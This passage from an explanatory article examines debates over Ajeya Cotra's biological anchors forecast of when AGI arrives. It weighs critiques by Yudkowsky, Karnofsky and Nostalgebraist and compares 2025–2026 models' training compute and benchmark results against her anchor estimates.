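Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He thought that a calculation from biology reveals little about when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. He also doubted that Cotra's approach would work at any size. He suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, if scaled up, would level off at about the ability of GPT-4. He expected any AGI that arrived as late as 2040 to be built by a method nobody yet knew how to use.

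Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He pointed out that Cotra had not assumed AGI would come from current methods. He argued that by the time anyone can afford her expensive route, somebody may have taken it or found a cheaper one, so unknown routes can only bring the date forward. He called the result a soft upper bound, and made the same case to sceptics in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

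Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in his dialogue, arguing that a method gives an upper bound only if it can produce AGI at all. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT design would probably not be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it would be, given enough compute and decades to develop new techniques and training environments.

Because Karnofsky's bound includes those decades of new techniques, it is a latest plausible date for a world in which research continues rather than a brute-force bound. That is easier to believe than a claim about 2020 methods alone. He also didn't use the report as a bound in his own forecast. His median was about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's, because he thought such an extraordinary prediction needed stronger evidence.

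Later events support parts of both positions. Language models have gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess. But developers also changed the network designs and added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so nobody has run the exact test he described. Alexander argues that progress has nonetheless been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. He finds only two sharp changes: the growth of training runs sped up around 2010, and AI abilities began improving faster around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. He does not think the second was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

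Critics of Alexander's verdict say it was that kind of change. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from reasoning, and a model of progress based on training compute would not have predicted that gain. Others answer that the gain was a one-time one, because a model that thinks for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person.

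The gain from reasoning looks too small to settle the matter. On some tests, reasoning improved early models' results by perhaps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, which is one order of magnitude out of Cotra's twelve. But Yudkowsky's general point, that the compute needed for a given result depends on what researchers know, has held up well, and Cotra's largest error was about how quickly that knowledge would grow. His conclusion that the method reveals little about the date seems too strong, since the same compute requirement with more accurate growth rates gives a date in the early 2030s. Many current forecasts are close to that date, but some of them build on Cotra's work, so the agreement is not independent.

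David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a related weakness in the requirement itself. Cotra estimated that human designs fall short of the brain by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, partly by comparing other inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The requirement is meant to hold for the AI methods of 2020, so it should depend on those methods. But Schneider-Joseph notes that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though AI algorithms would have been very different.

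People have also disagreed about whether the calculation determined Cotra's answer. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts of AI always put it about 30 years away, and Cotra's median was 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that people he knew had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same report. In the discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that Cotra's date reflected social pressure, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the conclusion respectable. The reader noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she credited it largely to further thought and conversation rather than new events.

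The reply was that she had little choice about the most important input, because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed. That is a fair defence of that input, but her 2022 revision changed about five others, which shows that the model could have produced a range of reasonable-looking dates.

Critics also question how much combining many rough guesses reduces the error. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of only about five. But Cotra's inputs could be wrong by much more than a factor of two, and their errors may not cancel. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors hardly affected her date, since a forecast using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days gives nearly the same result. That supports her median date, but not the spread of dates around it. Cotra used single values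 for the growth rates and put uncertainty mainly on the computing requirement, so she gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

### Nostalgebraist and Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation gets cheaper indefinitely, even simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution becomes affordable, so the biological details hardly matter.

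Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that a calculation can still be informative if we grant them. The meteor comparison is too generous, because a meteor strike is very unlikely within decades, while many engineers expected chips to improve more slowly and Cotra herself assumed that the improvement would eventually stop.

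Her forecast depended more on hardware for later dates. In her trends, cheaper computation supplies about 30% of the yearly growth while spending is also rising. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years, and reaches 1% of US GDP in the early 2040s. After that, hardware supplies about half of the remaining growth. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore applies to some extent to her median date and much more to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which she expected to become affordable later, if at all.

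Moore's law has done little to limit training compute so far. Cheaper hardware contributed only about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending contributed most of the rest. If chips had stopped improving in 2020, the largest training runs would still have grown enormously. Nostalgebraist made a better prediction almost in passing, warning readers not to trust a forecast of algorithmic progress based on a single study of image classifiers.

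### Present systems beside the anchors

The strongest AI systems now offer some direct evidence about how much computing power artificial general intelligence needs. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025, and GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth as much. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, while most of the year's Claude models took no more than 10²⁶.

The table compares Astra with the main estimates. Those estimates are based on older methods, so the last column is calculated as if better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of four every year, starting from 2020 for Cotra's anchors and from 2022 for the other two. The anchor figures are Cotra's own medians. Epoch AI's guide to her report gives different midpoints for two of them, about 10³² FLOP for the short-horizon network and 10³⁷ for the long-horizon one.

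| Estimate | Training FLOP | Multiple of Astra's compute | Multiple after allowing for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 10 | 0.0024 |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 10,000 | 2.4 |
| Crox's revised requirement | 2 × 10³² | 200,000 | 800 |
| Direct Approach, worked example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 million | 120,000 |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 10¹¹ | 24 million |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ | 24 billion |

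If the lifetime anchor had been right, transformative AI should exist by now. Even if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, Astra's effective compute would be about six times the anchor's estimate. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 5%, so its failure does not count against her forecast.

Astra does not yet provide a test of the short-horizon anchor, because whether it has reached the anchor depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress yields a twofold saving in compute each year, the anchor is still 160 times Astra's effective compute, but with a tenfold yearly saving, Astra's effective compute is 100 times the anchor. Epoch AI's midpoint for the anchor is ten times higher, which changes these factors to 1,600 and 10. The measured savings may also not carry over to AGI. The larger anchors are out of reach on all but the highest estimates of algorithmic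 progress, so present systems don't show whether that much compute would be enough.

Alexander thinks present systems already rule out the shortest horizons. He cites METR's measurements, which rate tasks by how long they take a human expert. By February 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but it was not AGI. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can usually divide a project into parts that take less than a year each.

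But METR's measure differs from Cotra's. Her horizon depends on how soon useful feedback arrives, which may be long before the end of a task that takes a person all day. For example, a programmer can test each function as soon as it is written. Developers trained these models largely to predict the next word, which has a very short horizon, and the models can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this makes the short-horizon anchor more believable.

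The abilities and limits of these models fit this interpretation fairly well. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. AGI may require other abilities, but AI trained with roughly today's compute can already help solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

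The same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

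Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but choosing a worthwhile question or recognising the main finding among many results is harder to score. Cotra intended the longer horizons for abilities like these. But Epoch AI's test is one organisation's work, and its results cannot distinguish a lack of compute from a lack of suitable training tasks.

### Whether AGI already exists

Some people think we already know how much compute AGI needs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the language models of that year had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They pointed to the models' generality, since earlier programs each did one job, while a language model can attempt almost anything people can put into words. A reader at Astral Codex Ten made a similar point in 2026, saying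 that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas with a language model the only question is how well it does each task.

Alexander, by contrast, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet invented AGI. He looks for the ability to carry out long projects as well as short tasks. The RAND definition by Sarma and colleagues also sets a higher standard than generality alone, since it requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. Epoch AI's results suggest that present models do not meet that standard in at least one kind of office work. Cotra's target, an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, is further away still.

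Even among demanding definitions of AGI, the odds depend on which one is used. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave Cotra's odds of reaching three milestones within the year, any of which could reasonably be called AGI: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms top human experts, and 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people.

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI took no more than the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, and Cotra's lifetime anchor was a valid upper bound, though 500 times higher than necessary. If Alexander is right, the methods of 2026 have not produced AGI with 10²⁷ FLOP, so no existing system can confirm any of the larger estimates. That does not establish a lower bound, because a better method might succeed with the same amount or less.
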